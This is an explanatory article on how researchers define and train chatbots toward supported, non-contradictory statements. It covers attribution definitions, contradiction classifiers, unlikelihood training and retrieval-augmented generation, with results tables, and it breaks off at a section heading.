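# Training Chatbots to Make Only Supported Statements

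## What makes a chatbot's statement supported

Most chatbots run on a language model, a system that has learned to write by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text. They write fluently on almost any subject, but some of their claims lack support, such as a wrong date, a court case that never happened, or a detail missing from the document the user supplied. Many researchers call this hallucination. A more exact name is unsupported statement, meaning a claim that the relevant evidence does not back, whether or not the claim is true. Evidence here means the text someone checks the response against, such as a supplied passage, a search result or a cited web page. Researchers have tried several ways to train chatbots to avoid unsupported statements, and all of them need some rule for deciding which statements count as unsupported.

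A short exchange about surfing shows why it is hard to write a rule for what counts as supported. *FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) takes it from a collection of conversations in which one person plays a curious learner and another plays a knowledgeable chatbot. The person playing the chatbot has a Wikipedia passage and should use it to reply, a task that researchers call knowledge-grounded dialogue. The learner would love to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the chatbot surfs. The passage only defines surfing as riding the forward or deep face of a moving wave, which usually carries the surfer towards the shore. The person playing the chatbot answers, "I absolutely love to surf", adds that riding the forward face of a wave is exhilarating, and asks whether there are a lot of sharks nearby.

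The passage supports only the part of that reply about the forward face of the wave. The person typing may have surfed every weekend, but the same words from a chatbot would be false, since a program has no body and cannot surf. The reply fits the earlier conversation well. It is useful in that it answers the question and keeps the conversation going, though a learner who wanted to know something about surfing gets little out of it.

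So support relates a claim to a text, truth relates it to the world, and consistency relates it to what the speakers said before. In the next turn, asked where they like to surf, the speaker mentions a hidden cove nearby and adds that good waves occur mainly in the Pacific ocean. The cove is consistent with the earlier claim to surf but has no more support than that claim had. The new passage doesn't support "Pacific" either, since it places good waves mainly in "the ocean", with some in lakes and rivers.

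### Defining support

Dziri and colleagues put the definition in logical form. Let $u_n$ be the $n$-th utterance in a conversation and $K_n$ the set of evidence sentences available at that point. The utterance is faithful to the evidence if and only if

$$\exists\, \Gamma_n \subseteq K_n,\ \Gamma_n \neq \emptyset,\ \text{such that } \Gamma_n \models u_n.$$

The symbol $\models$ stands for entailment, which means that $u_n$ must be true whenever every sentence in $\Gamma_n$ is true. The condition therefore requires some non-empty part of the evidence to guarantee the whole utterance. In this literature, "attributable" means the same as "faithful". The condition does not refer to the real world or to the earlier conversation, although a reader may need the conversation to work out what $u_n$ means.

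Nobody applies this standard literally. If they did, two web pages that contradict each other would entail any reply, because they can't both be true. Annotators also accept small common-sense inferences, such as that a woman who has driven to work every day for three years can drive. And the approved rewrite of the surfing reply begins by explaining that the speaker is a virtual bot and cannot surf, which the Wikipedia passage does not entail either. Dziri and colleagues wanted replies to acknowledge that the speaker is a bot and to admit ignorance when the passage holds no answer, so in practice those admissions are allowed without support from the passage.

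*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simpler test that raters can use without training in logic, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement $s$ passes if an ordinary hearer would agree to the sentence "According to $P$, $s$", where $P$ is the source. Raters first read the response and the conversation, with the source hidden, and judge whether they can understand all of the information in the response. If they can, they then see the source and judge whether it supports all of that information.

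Suppose a user discussing George Harrison's first solo album asks how old he was when it came out, and the system responds "he was 25 years old". Raters can't judge this reply on its own because "he" could be anyone, so they judge its meaning in context, which is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports that statement, since his age can be calculated from the two dates. Raters don't see the source during the first step because those who can see it tend to fill the gaps in a vague reply themselves.

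The second step is strict. If the source gives only 1904 as the date the New York subway opened and the reply gives "late 1904", the reply fails. Pairs of trained raters agreed on this step 88 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Their agreement with two of the paper's authors, who rated a small sample as experts, was lower, at 78 per cent on question answering and 86 per cent on summaries. Many of the disagreements over answers concerned names. For example, a reply about John Mayer's charity drew on a page that called him only "mayer", and the experts did not assume this was the same man. AIS applies only to statements, not to questions or commands.

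Both definitions give a yes-or-no answer. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) instead used five labels to audit conversations, building on the BEGIN benchmark. An entailed reply is one that the passage fully supports. A hallucinated reply is one that a reader cannot verify from the passage, even if it happens to be true. A partly hallucinated reply mixes the two, and the surfing reply received this label. A generic reply, such as "Sounds good", has no factual content. An uncooperative reply is fully supported by the passage but misleads the other speaker or ignores what they asked. One example would be reciting the Wikipedia definition in answer to "Do you surf?"

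The categories are not fully settled. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) kept only three in the benchmark's own paper, *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*: fully attributable, not attributable and generic. In a pilot, they had tried to separate unsupported additions from contradictions and off-topic replies, but found the boundaries too hard to define. They labeled generic replies separately because "I don't know about that" should not be penalized as heavily as a misleading claim.

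### How support, truth and consistency come apart

A true statement can lack support. In one of the AIS examples, a reply says that the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. This is correct, but the reply fails because its source, a passage about Liverpool Football Club, names the musical without giving the year. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of tests for automatic support-checkers, also deliberately ignores truth. It argues that judging a claim against the world at large depends on the judge's own knowledge and beliefs, whereas judging it against a given text is a better-defined task.

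A statement can be supported by a quotation and still be false, so a citation is not proof. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that answers questions and gives a word-for-word quotation as evidence. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked this false answer as plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, raters judged 59.3 per cent of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported. When raters compared the same answers, without the quotations, to reference answers, they judged only 22.2 per cent truthful and informative.

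Careless instructions do not explain the gap, since the guidelines told raters that an answer they knew to be false was not supported, and the raters' comments suggest that they noticed the problem. Menick and colleagues point instead to a lack of sources for some true answers. Hardly anyone publishes a page denying that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so a system that must quote something has nothing to quote for the true answer. Many pages debunk the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, and GopherCite's answer about that myth was both supported and true.

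Some models are better at keeping to a supplied document, and others at answering factual questions from memory. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested these abilities separately in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. OpenAI's o3 scored 36 per cent on keeping to the document and 57 per cent on answering from memory, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70 and 31 per cent.

A statement can be consistent with the conversation without being true or supported by a source. In another AIS example, a user asks which album the band The Verve released besides *A Northern Soul*, and the model repeats part of an earlier answer about *A Northern Soul*. The reply is fully consistent with the conversation, but all five raters found that the supplied passage did not support it. Consistency can also conflict with truth, because if a chatbot has claimed to surf, an honest next reply must contradict that claim.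 The field's terms do not clearly separate consistency from support. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes "factuality" hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, from "faithfulness" hallucinations, which depart from the supplied text. *HAD* (2025) also counts contradictions within a response as failures of faithfulness.

A supported reply may still not be useful. Under AIS, raters ignore relevance as well as the quality of the source. When asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, one model listed its leading bands, and the reply passed. A system scored on support alone can therefore do well by writing very little. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by first disqualifying replies that fail to address the request. In one of its examples, a user asks for the main reasons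 a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the reply is that the company "faced challenges". The document supports this reply, but the reply doesn't help the user.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, build the same concern into a formula. Suppose that a response contains $C$ checkable claims and that search results support $S$ of them. Precision is $P = S/C$. Recall is $R = \min(S/K, 1)$, where $K$ is the median number of claims in responses to that kind of prompt. The score combines them:

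$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With $K = 20$, a response of five claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, and scores 0.4. A response with 16 supported claims and four unsupported ones scores 0.8. Whether recall should count this much relative to precision depends on the use, and a doctor might well prefer the shorter response.

### Opinions and invented experience

The definitions differ most on opinions and personal remarks, such as "I absolutely love to surf". In *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) wanted a system that informs people and shares only what a reader can verify, so they ruled out subjective remarks and invented personal traits, such as "I love dogs, too!" The five-label audit also counts opinions, feelings and personal experiences as hallucinated unless the passage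 supports them. The AIS guidelines do the same, and fail a reply about Versailles for adding that Louis XIV was "a very good person".

Other researchers exempt such remarks. *TRUE* excludes opinions and chit-chat from its definition of factual information. *DialFact* (2021), a benchmark for fact-checking conversations, puts personal opinions and personal information in a separate "non-verifiable" class. Jacovi and colleagues accept claims that "do not require grounding". Google's LaMDA project considered only responses that make claims about the outside world, and measured groundedness as the share of these that known sources support.

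The argument for exempting unverifiable statements is that checking them would be unfair. Song and colleagues found that an earlier method extracted lines such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" as facts to check, although no search could confirm or refute them. The size of the problem depends on the kind of writing. Model-written stories contained 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence, compared with 2.31 in continuations of recent non-fiction books, so a checker that tests everything would unfairly penalize fiction. The instructions quoted in *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of VeriScore, still leave out personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals and advice, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure.

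The exemption seems right for opinions and stories, but much less so for a chatbot's invented biography. A chatbot that says it has surfed is making a false factual claim, and a checker that skips personal experience would miss it. The same conversations will also show a higher hallucination rate under a strict definition than under one that doesn't count personal remarks.

### How developers train a chatbot

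Training starts with next-word prediction. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or token, which may be part of a word). Developers then adjust the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. With enough text, the model learns grammar and many facts. But the objective favours plausible text, as Jacovi and colleagues note, and does not directly reward accuracy.

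Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good conversations. For knowledge-grounded dialogue Rashkin and colleagues minimise this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, e)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the words of the human reply $y$, $y_{<i}$ the words before the $i$-th, $x$ the conversation and $e$ the evidence. The loss falls as the model gives the human's words a higher probability. The formula has no term for whether $e$ supports $y$, so if the human reply says "I love surfing", the model learns to produce that too.

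Preference training uses comparisons between responses instead of example answers to copy. People, or an automatic check, pick the better of two responses, and developers train the model to favour responses like the one chosen. Developers commonly do this by training a second model on those choices to predict which response people would prefer, as Menick and colleagues did. They use its prediction as a score, called the reward.

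In reinforcement learning, the chatbot model writes responses, each response receives a reward, and developers adjust the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The reward can come from a model of human preferences, a critic (a model trained to judge whether evidence supports a response), or both. GopherCite's reward combined predicted preference with predictions of whether raters would find the answer plausible and supported. If the reward were based only on preference, and raters preferred warm replies in which the chatbot says it surfs, training would teach the model to make that claim.

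## Training chatbots not to contradict themselves, 2018–2020

Some of the earliest attempts to train errors out of chatbots dealt with contradictions, which a reader can spot without looking anything up. The chatbot in *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015) said it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when asked "what do you do?" immediately afterwards. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, trained a chatbot on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation, and it also contradicted itself. It answered three questions about where it lived with Los Angeles, Madrid and England, and gave its age first as 16 and then as 18.

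Chatbots make these mistakes because they are trained to predict the next word. Thousands of people with different homes and jobs wrote the training conversations, and the model learns which reply is most likely across all of them. Li, Galley and colleagues call this reply a consensus response. A small change in a question's wording can make a different person's answer the most likely one.

One remedy was to give the chatbot a character. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to write 1,155 personas, each a list of at least five short sentences such as "I am an artist" and "I have four children". Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing a randomly assigned persona. The resulting 10,907 conversations make up the Persona-Chat dataset. A chatbot trained on them reads its persona and the conversation so far before it replies.

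Giving a chatbot a persona to read did not make it much more consistent. People who chatted with a model that selects its replies from existing ones rated its consistency at 3.44 out of 5 with a persona and 3.36 without, while human partners scored 4.36. With 100 conversations per model and widely varying ratings, the gain could easily be due to chance. People also rated the model less engaging with a persona, at 3.50 compared with 3.88 without.

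### Re-ranking replies with a contradiction classifier

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) treated the problem as one of natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (a neutral pair). Training such a classifier takes many labeled pairs, and the paper describes a low-effort way to get them. Workers reduced each persona sentence to a triple, so that "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). Software then attached the triples to lines of conversation that seemed to express the same fact.

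The labels follow from the triples. Two sentences with the same triple are labeled as entailing each other. Contradictions come from replacing "like" with "dislike", one job with another, or one number with another, as in "3 sisters" and "four sisters". Sentences about unrelated facts, such as owning a car and owning a pet, are neutral. The resulting dataset, Dialogue NLI, has 310,110 training pairs.

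Welleck and colleagues define contradiction more broadly than logicians do. They count two statements as contradictory if the same persona is unlikely to say both, even if both could be true. For example, they treat "I am a lawyer" and "I am a doctor" as a contradiction, as well as disliking sporting events and looking forward to a basketball game.

The best classifier was right on 92 per cent of test pairs whose labels human checkers had confirmed. A classifier trained on sentence pairs from image captions was right on only 47 per cent, so the conversational data mattered. In the published version, Welleck and colleagues list some surprising errors that the best classifier made. It labeled "i have two part time jobs" and "i have 7 part time jobs" as neutral. It also gave that label to a pair in which the speaker lives in Hawaii and in New York.

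The classifier then served as a filter. The chatbot scores a list of candidate replies, and the classifier compares each one with every sentence of the persona. Let $s_i$ be the chatbot's score for the $i$-th candidate, with the candidates in order from best to worst. Let $c_i$ be the classifier's highest confidence that this candidate contradicts a persona sentence, or zero if it finds no contradiction. The new score is

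$$s_i' = s_i - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,c_i.$$

The experiments used $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 10$. With these values, if the classifier assigns probability 1 to the top candidate being a contradiction, that candidate's score drops to $s_{10}$, the tenth candidate's original score. In one example, the persona includes "i love country music", but the chatbot's two highest-ranked replies were "yes. i do not like country though" and "i hate country music. you?" The classifier flagged both, and replies such as "i really like country" moved ahead of them.

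In the main test, each list contained the real human reply, ten candidates that agreed with the persona, ten that contradicted it and ten random ones. On questions about what the character owns, the chatbot ranked a contradiction first 32.5 per cent of the time before re-ranking and 9.0 per cent after. The figure fell from 17.6 to 4.1 per cent for likes and dislikes, and from 8.0 to 5.7 per cent for personal attributes. The chatbot also chose the real human reply slightly more often, so improving consistency did not reduce quality on this test.

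Re-ranking helped less in live conversations. Over 100 conversations with each version, people marked 23 per cent of the original chatbot's replies as contradictory, compared with 19 per cent for the re-ranked version. A statistical correction for harsh and lenient judges changed the estimates to 25 and 16 per cent, with wide margins of error. The earlier test was easier because every list contained at least eleven replies that fitted the persona. Re-ranking can only choose among the candidates it is given, and it does not change the chatbot's own tendency to rank contradictory replies highly.

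### Unlikelihood training

To change the chatbot itself, researchers borrowed a method invented to stop language models from repeating themselves. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, and *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied it to contradictions.

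Ordinary training uses only good examples, and its loss for a word with probability $p$ is $-\log p$. Now suppose the word belongs to a bad reply. The model should write something else, and the probability that it does so is $1-p$. Putting $1-p$ where $p$ stood gives the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$, which shrinks as $p$ falls towards 0. For a whole bad reply $y^-$ to a conversation $x$, the losses for the separate words add up:

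$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t} \log\bigl(1 - p(y^-_t \mid y^-_{<t}, x)\bigr).$$

The full objective is $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}$ is the ordinary loss on good replies and $\alpha$ weights the penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}$.

Suppose a chatbot has said that it does not like running, and the bad reply is "I love running". After "I", the model gives the word "love" some probability $p$. With natural logarithms, the two losses are:

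| Probability $p$ of the word | Ordinary loss, if the reply is good | Unlikelihood loss, if the reply is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The penalty is about 22 times as large at a probability of 0.9 as at 0.1, but the effect on training is less extreme. A language model computes a raw score for each word and then converts the scores into probabilities, and the slope of the penalty with respect to the penalized word's raw score is $p$. Training therefore pushes that score down nine times as hard at 0.9 as at 0.1, and hardly at all once the word is improbable.

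As the bad word's score falls, the scores of all other words rise, and words that were already likely gain the most. The penalty therefore doesn't teach the model what to say instead, which it has to learn from the good replies.

Li and colleagues took their examples from Dialogue NLI, using entailing and neutral pairs as good examples and contradictory pairs as bad ones. The penalty applies to every word of a bad reply, including harmless ones such as "I", but good replies beginning with "I" raise that word's probability again.

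Li and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. The lower a text's perplexity, the more likely the model is to produce it. Before unlikelihood training, contradictory replies had a perplexity of 12.5 and neutral ones 36.7, so the model was more likely to contradict itself than to change the subject. They suggest that this is because contradictions reuse so many words from the earlier line. Given one reply of each type, the model rated the neutral one more likely only 18 per cent of the time.

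After unlikelihood training, the perplexity of contradictions was 248.9 and the model preferred the neutral reply 78 per cent of the time. The running example shows that the model took the earlier line into account and had not just learned to avoid certain phrases. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the earlier line was "I do not like running though", but lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when the line was "I do like running though".

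Fluency fell only slightly, with perplexity on ordinary persona conversations rising from 11.4 to 11.9. But the gain in consistency was smaller when the model had a whole conversation to take into account. In that setting, it ranked the neutral reply above the contradictory one 70 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent.

All these figures measure the probability the model assigns to sentences that people had already written. A later paper pointed out that Li and colleagues did not let the chatbot talk freely and count its contradictions. The technique still remained in use. *MoCoRP* (2025), a paper on persona consistency, notes that BoB applied unlikelihood training with sentence pairs that did not come from conversations.

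### Contradictions beyond the persona

That later paper was *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020). Dialogue NLI covers only the personal facts in Persona-Chat, but a chatbot can contradict itself on any subject. For the paper's dataset, DECODE, workers read the start of an existing conversation and added one or two lines, so that the last line contradicted something the same speaker had said. They also marked the lines it contradicted. This produced 17,713 contradictory conversations, and three other workers confirmed the contradiction in each of the 4,121 used for validation and testing.

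A separate test set has 764 conversations between people and real chatbots. Half of the conversations end with the chatbot contradicting itself. In one, the chatbot says "I am a stay at home mom". When the person asks how many kids it has, it replies that it doesn't have any yet but plans on getting married soon.

Nie and colleagues compared two ways of building a detector. The simpler one reads the whole conversation as a single text. The other pairs the last line $u_n$ with each earlier line $u_i$ by the same speaker, estimates the probability $f(u_i, u_n)$ of a contradiction for each pair, and takes the highest:

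$$\hat{y} = \max_i f(u_i, u_n).$$

The whole-text detector was more accurate on conversations written by people, at 97 per cent against 93 for the pairwise detector. On the chatbot conversations, the whole-text detector's accuracy fell to 70 per cent, while the pairwise detector's fell to 85.

A further test suggests why. The researchers deleted the earlier lines that the last line contradicted, so no contradiction remained. The pairwise detector recognised this 78 per cent of the time. The whole-text detector managed only 34 per cent, apparently because it had learned what deliberately written contradictions tend to look like and wasn't checking the last line against the earlier ones. A pairwise detector trained on Dialogue NLI instead of DECODE scored 75 per cent on the chatbot conversations.

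Those test sets contain equal numbers of contradictory and consistent conversations. In the raw chats, only 381 of 8,933 lines were contradictions, even though some workers had tried to make the chatbots contradict themselves. The best detector caught 74 per cent of the contradictions, but only 24 per cent of the lines it flagged were contradictions. A developer who blocked every flagged reply would lose about three consistent replies for each contradiction stopped.

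False alarms do less harm in re-ranking, because the chatbot simply uses the next candidate reply. In the version published in 2021, Nie and colleagues tried re-ranking on BlenderBot, then one of the strongest open chatbots, at points in conversations where it had contradicted itself. When BlenderBot used its usual search for the most probable wording, human judges found contradictions in 84 per cent of its replies, and in 55 per cent after re-ranking. When it drew 40 candidates at random from its likely wordings, re-ranking reduced contradictions from 70 to 40 per cent. More varied candidates helped because the usual search often produced ten rewordings of the same contradiction.

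These were the hardest cases. The 2020 version had used an even mix of points where BlenderBot had and had not contradicted itself. On that mix, re-ranking the results of the usual search made a smaller difference, from 38 to 32 per cent.

After the detector had picked the best of the 40 candidates, it flagged only 2.6 per cent of the chosen replies as contradictory, while people found contradictions in 40 per cent. Using a detector to choose replies also selects those whose contradictions it misses, so its own score exaggerates the improvement.

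### Consistent and still unsupported

None of these methods checks replies against facts about the world, so a chatbot that keeps to the persona of an artist with four children makes the same false claims every time. More recent methods, known as consistency training, teach a model to give the same answer however the user frames the question, but they don't check whether that answer is true either.

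The treatment of neutral sentences shows that a chatbot's statements can be consistent without being supported. Suppose a chatbot with a persona about country music says that a certain bridge opened in 1932. Nothing in the persona entails or contradicts the date, so a check for support against the persona would reject the claim. In Dialogue NLI the pair would be neutral, and unlikelihood training would use it as a good example, making the claim more probable. DECODE merges entailing and neutral pairs into a single "non-contradiction" class, so detectors trained on it don't learn to distinguish supported claims from unrelated ones. Unsurprisingly, classifiers trained on either dataset did worse than chance when Dziri and colleagues tested them in 2022 as detectors of unsupported replies.

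## Supplying documents and steering responses towards them, 2018–2021

A chatbot that reads only its persona and the conversation has no evidence for a claim about when a bridge opened. Another line of research supplied evidence by giving the model passages to read before each reply. Most of this work used the conversations collected in *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), which include the exchange about surfing.

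### Collecting the Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues

The dataset covers 1,365 topics, such as Gouda cheese, bowling and Arnold Schwarzenegger. To find subjects that people naturally chat about, Dinan and colleagues had workers match lines from the Persona-Chat personas to Wikipedia pages. Two other workers then talked about a topic, one as the "apprentice", a curious learner, and the other as the "wizard", who could read Wikipedia.

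Before each of the wizard's turns, a search system looked for Wikipedia articles that shared words with the topic and the last two messages. It showed the wizard the openings of the best matches, about 61 sentences in all. The wizard clicked the sentence most relevant to the reply they had in mind, then wrote the reply. If they weren't using any of the sentences, they clicked "no sentence used", which they did 6.2 per cent of the time. The apprentice saw only the reply. The dataset has 22,311 conversations and 201,999 turns, and it records the wizard's selection for each reply.

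The instructions told wizards to work the passage into a relevant reply rather than parrot it, and to do so in a fun and engaging way if possible. This improves the conversation but also encourages additions like "I absolutely love to surf".

A model trained on these conversations takes the wizard's place. It receives the topic, the conversation so far and the sentences that the same search system finds, and it produces the wizard's next message. Dinan and colleagues built some models that pick a reply from the training conversations and others that write their own. A writing model first selects the sentence that best matches the conversation. It then reads the two together and writes a reply word by word. One version learns both steps at once by minimising

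$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{knowledge}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the ordinary next-word loss on the human wizard's reply, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{knowledge}}$ penalizes the model for choosing a different sentence from the one the wizard chose, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

Choosing the sentence was difficult. On familiar topics, the best selector picked the same sentence as the human wizard 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for random choice. A writing model that used this kind of selector scored 18.9 out of 100 for word overlap with the human reply, and 30.6 when researchers gave it the sentence the human had chosen.

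People who chatted with this model about familiar topics rated the conversation 2.92 out of 5, compared with 2.11 for a writing model without access to Wikipedia and 4.13 for human partners. The best reply-picking model scored 3.43, higher than either writing model, but it could only reuse old replies. When asked what to visit in Ireland, a topic missing from its training conversations, it recommended "the Thrace, Crete, and the Ionian Islands".

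The writing model copied large pieces of Wikipedia and was usually accurate, though it sometimes got a date or a name wrong. It also attached correct facts to the wrong subject. In a conversation about Granny Smith apples, it wrote that they had "been grown for thousands of years in asia and europe", which is true of apples in general but not of that variety.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, replaced the word-matching search with one that could be trained. They mainly fine-tuned BART, a language model with about 400 million adjustable numbers, on the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. Without retrieval, BART's only source of facts was its training. In a conversation about the French footballer Thierry Henry, it generated the false claim that he "was born in 1931 and played for England's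 youth teams".

With retrieval, the system first encodes the conversation $x$ as a list of numbers, $q(x)$. It has already encoded each of about 21 million Wikipedia passages, roughly 100 words long, as a list $d(z)$ of the same length. It scores each passage $z$ by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written $q(x)\cdot d(z)$. It keeps the highest-scoring passages, usually five, and converts their scores into probabilities $p_\eta(z \mid x)$. BART then generates a reply from the conversation and these passages.

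Shuster and colleagues compared several ways of combining the passages. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model reads the conversation alongside one passage at a time. Let $p_\theta(y_l \mid x, z, y_{<l})$ be the probability it then gives to the $l$-th word of the reply. RAG-Sequence calculates the probability of the whole reply for each passage and takes a weighted average:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{l} p_\theta(y_l \mid x, z, y_{<l}).$$

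RAG-Token takes the average separately at every word:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{l} \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y_l \mid x, z, y_{<l}).$$

Suppose the system finds passages about two different footballers and gives each passage a probability of 0.5. One passage contains a birth year, the other names a club, and a possible reply includes both details. The model gives each detail a probability of 0.9 when it reads the passage containing it, and 0.1 when it reads the other. RAG-Sequence multiplies the two probabilities within each passage and then averages the results, which gives the pair a probability of $0.5(0.9 \times 0.1) + 0.5(0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.09$. RAG-Token averages each detail's probability across the passages and then multiplies, which gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. RAG-Token is better at combining facts from several passages, but it also mixes up two people more easily.

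Both forms of RAG train the system to search as well as to write. Because $p_\eta$ appears in the formula, the ordinary loss on the human reply also adjusts how the system encodes conversations, so that it finds passages that make that reply more likely. The encodings of the passages stay fixed.

Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) also encodes the conversation with each passage separately. It then passes all the results to the decoder, which can use every passage at once as it writes the response. FiD does not use the retrieval probabilities, so training it does not improve the search. Shuster and colleagues therefore trained a search system with RAG and then used it in FiD, calling the combination FiD-RAG.

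Conversations also change subject, and a search based on the whole conversation may return passages about a subject the speakers have left. Searching on the last message alone was much worse, however, probably because a message like "when did he retire?" makes little sense by itself. RAG-Turn is a compromise that retrieves a separate set of passages $Z_t$ for each turn $x_t$. One variant combines the passages within each turn and then across turns, at every word:

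$$p(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_T) \approx \prod_{l} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{z \in Z_t} p_\eta(z \mid x_t)\, p_\theta(y_l \mid x_t, z, y_{<l}).$$

Another variant generates a candidate reply for each turn separately, then rescores the candidates to choose one. In the main experiments, the system treated the latest message as one turn and everything before it as another.

### Fewer false replies

Researchers from the same laboratory rated 100 replies on topics not in the training conversations. They marked a reply as hallucinated if some of it was incorrect or mixed up ideas, and as knowledgeable if some of it was correct and informative. A reply could receive both labels, and the researchers also judged whether it was engaging.

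| System | Passages | Hallucinated | Knowledgeable | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART without retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Turn, combining turns at every word | 5 | 15.6% | 94.3% | 73.0% |
| RAG-Turn, one candidate per turn | 5 | 21.0% | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |

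Shuster and colleagues summarise the result as a reduction of over 60 per cent in hallucinated responses. This figure matches the drop in percentage points, from 68.2 to 7.9 per cent. In relative terms, FiD-RAG reduced hallucinated responses by almost 90 per cent.

They also report larger gains on unfamiliar topics, measured by an automatic score, Knowledge F1, rather than by the raters. Knowledge F1 measures how many words a reply shares with the passage that the human wizard used. FiD-RAG raised it from 17.4 to 29.6 on familiar topics, which the model had trained on, and from 15.0 to 27.8 on unfamiliar ones, gains of 70 and 85 per cent. Retrieval added nearly the same number of points in both cases (12.2 and 12.8), so the percentages differ mainly because BART without retrieval did worse on unfamiliar topics.

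Shuster and colleagues conclude that factual accuracy does not seem to reduce conversational ability, but the table only partly supports this. With so few replies, FiD-RAG's lower engagement score could be due to chance, but RAG-Sequence's drop of 14 points probably isn't. Shuster and colleagues suggest that some models stuck too closely to the retrieved text. The RAG-Turn variant that writes one candidate per turn was as engaging as plain BART, but more than a fifth of its replies contained errors.

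The raters checked whether statements were false, not whether the passages supported them. FiD-RAG's reply about Thierry Henry began "I love him too!" and then called him the current manager of the club Monaco. Henry had left that job, but the researchers' copy of Wikipedia dated from when he still held it, so the passage supported an outdated claim. The opening contains no checkable error, but no passage supports it.

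### Why retrieval is not enough

Retrieval can find the wrong passage. On unfamiliar topics, the top passage from a RAG search contained the sentence the human wizard had chosen only about a quarter of the time, though other passages may have served just as well. Supplying 25 passages instead of five raised the share of hallucinated replies from 7.9 to 19.8 per cent for FiD-RAG and from 17.0 to 21.5 per cent for RAG-Token.

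A model may also make little use of a suitable passage. Shuster and colleagues tried RAG with three sizes of the chatbot BlenderBot. On familiar topics, Knowledge F1 fell from 23.9 for the smallest model to 20.2 for the largest. They suggest that the larger model may rely more on its conversational fluency and less on the passages.

The BEGIN benchmark shows how often models make unsupported statements even when they receive the evidence directly. Dziri and colleagues trained four systems on each of three collections of conversations and had people label about 12,000 of the replies. Of these, 70 per cent contained at least some unsupported information. One system received facts about television, including that Ringo Starr and George Carlin had narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine* and that *Pokémon* had over 750 episodes. It replied that *Pokémon* appeared in 1952, was created by Ringo Starr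 and directed by George Carlin, and had 100 episodes.

The training conversations are part of the cause, because models learn to imitate the unsupported replies in them. Rashkin and colleagues found first-person language in 44 per cent of the wizards' training replies, and an entailment classifier labelled only 23 per cent of the replies as entailed by the chosen sentence. Later human audits also found that most of the human replies were not fully supported.

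Newer models still make such errors. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) describes sticking to retrieved text as a significant challenge, especially when the text contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), models answering questions about scientific documents sometimes reversed a relationship stated in the evidence or added unsupported claims, even though the search had found the information they needed.

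Strict instructions to use only the evidence can stop a model from giving correct answers. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model with such instructions by giving it true but irrelevant passages. In all 147 cases, it declined to answer, although it could answer most of the questions correctly from memory.

### Control codes

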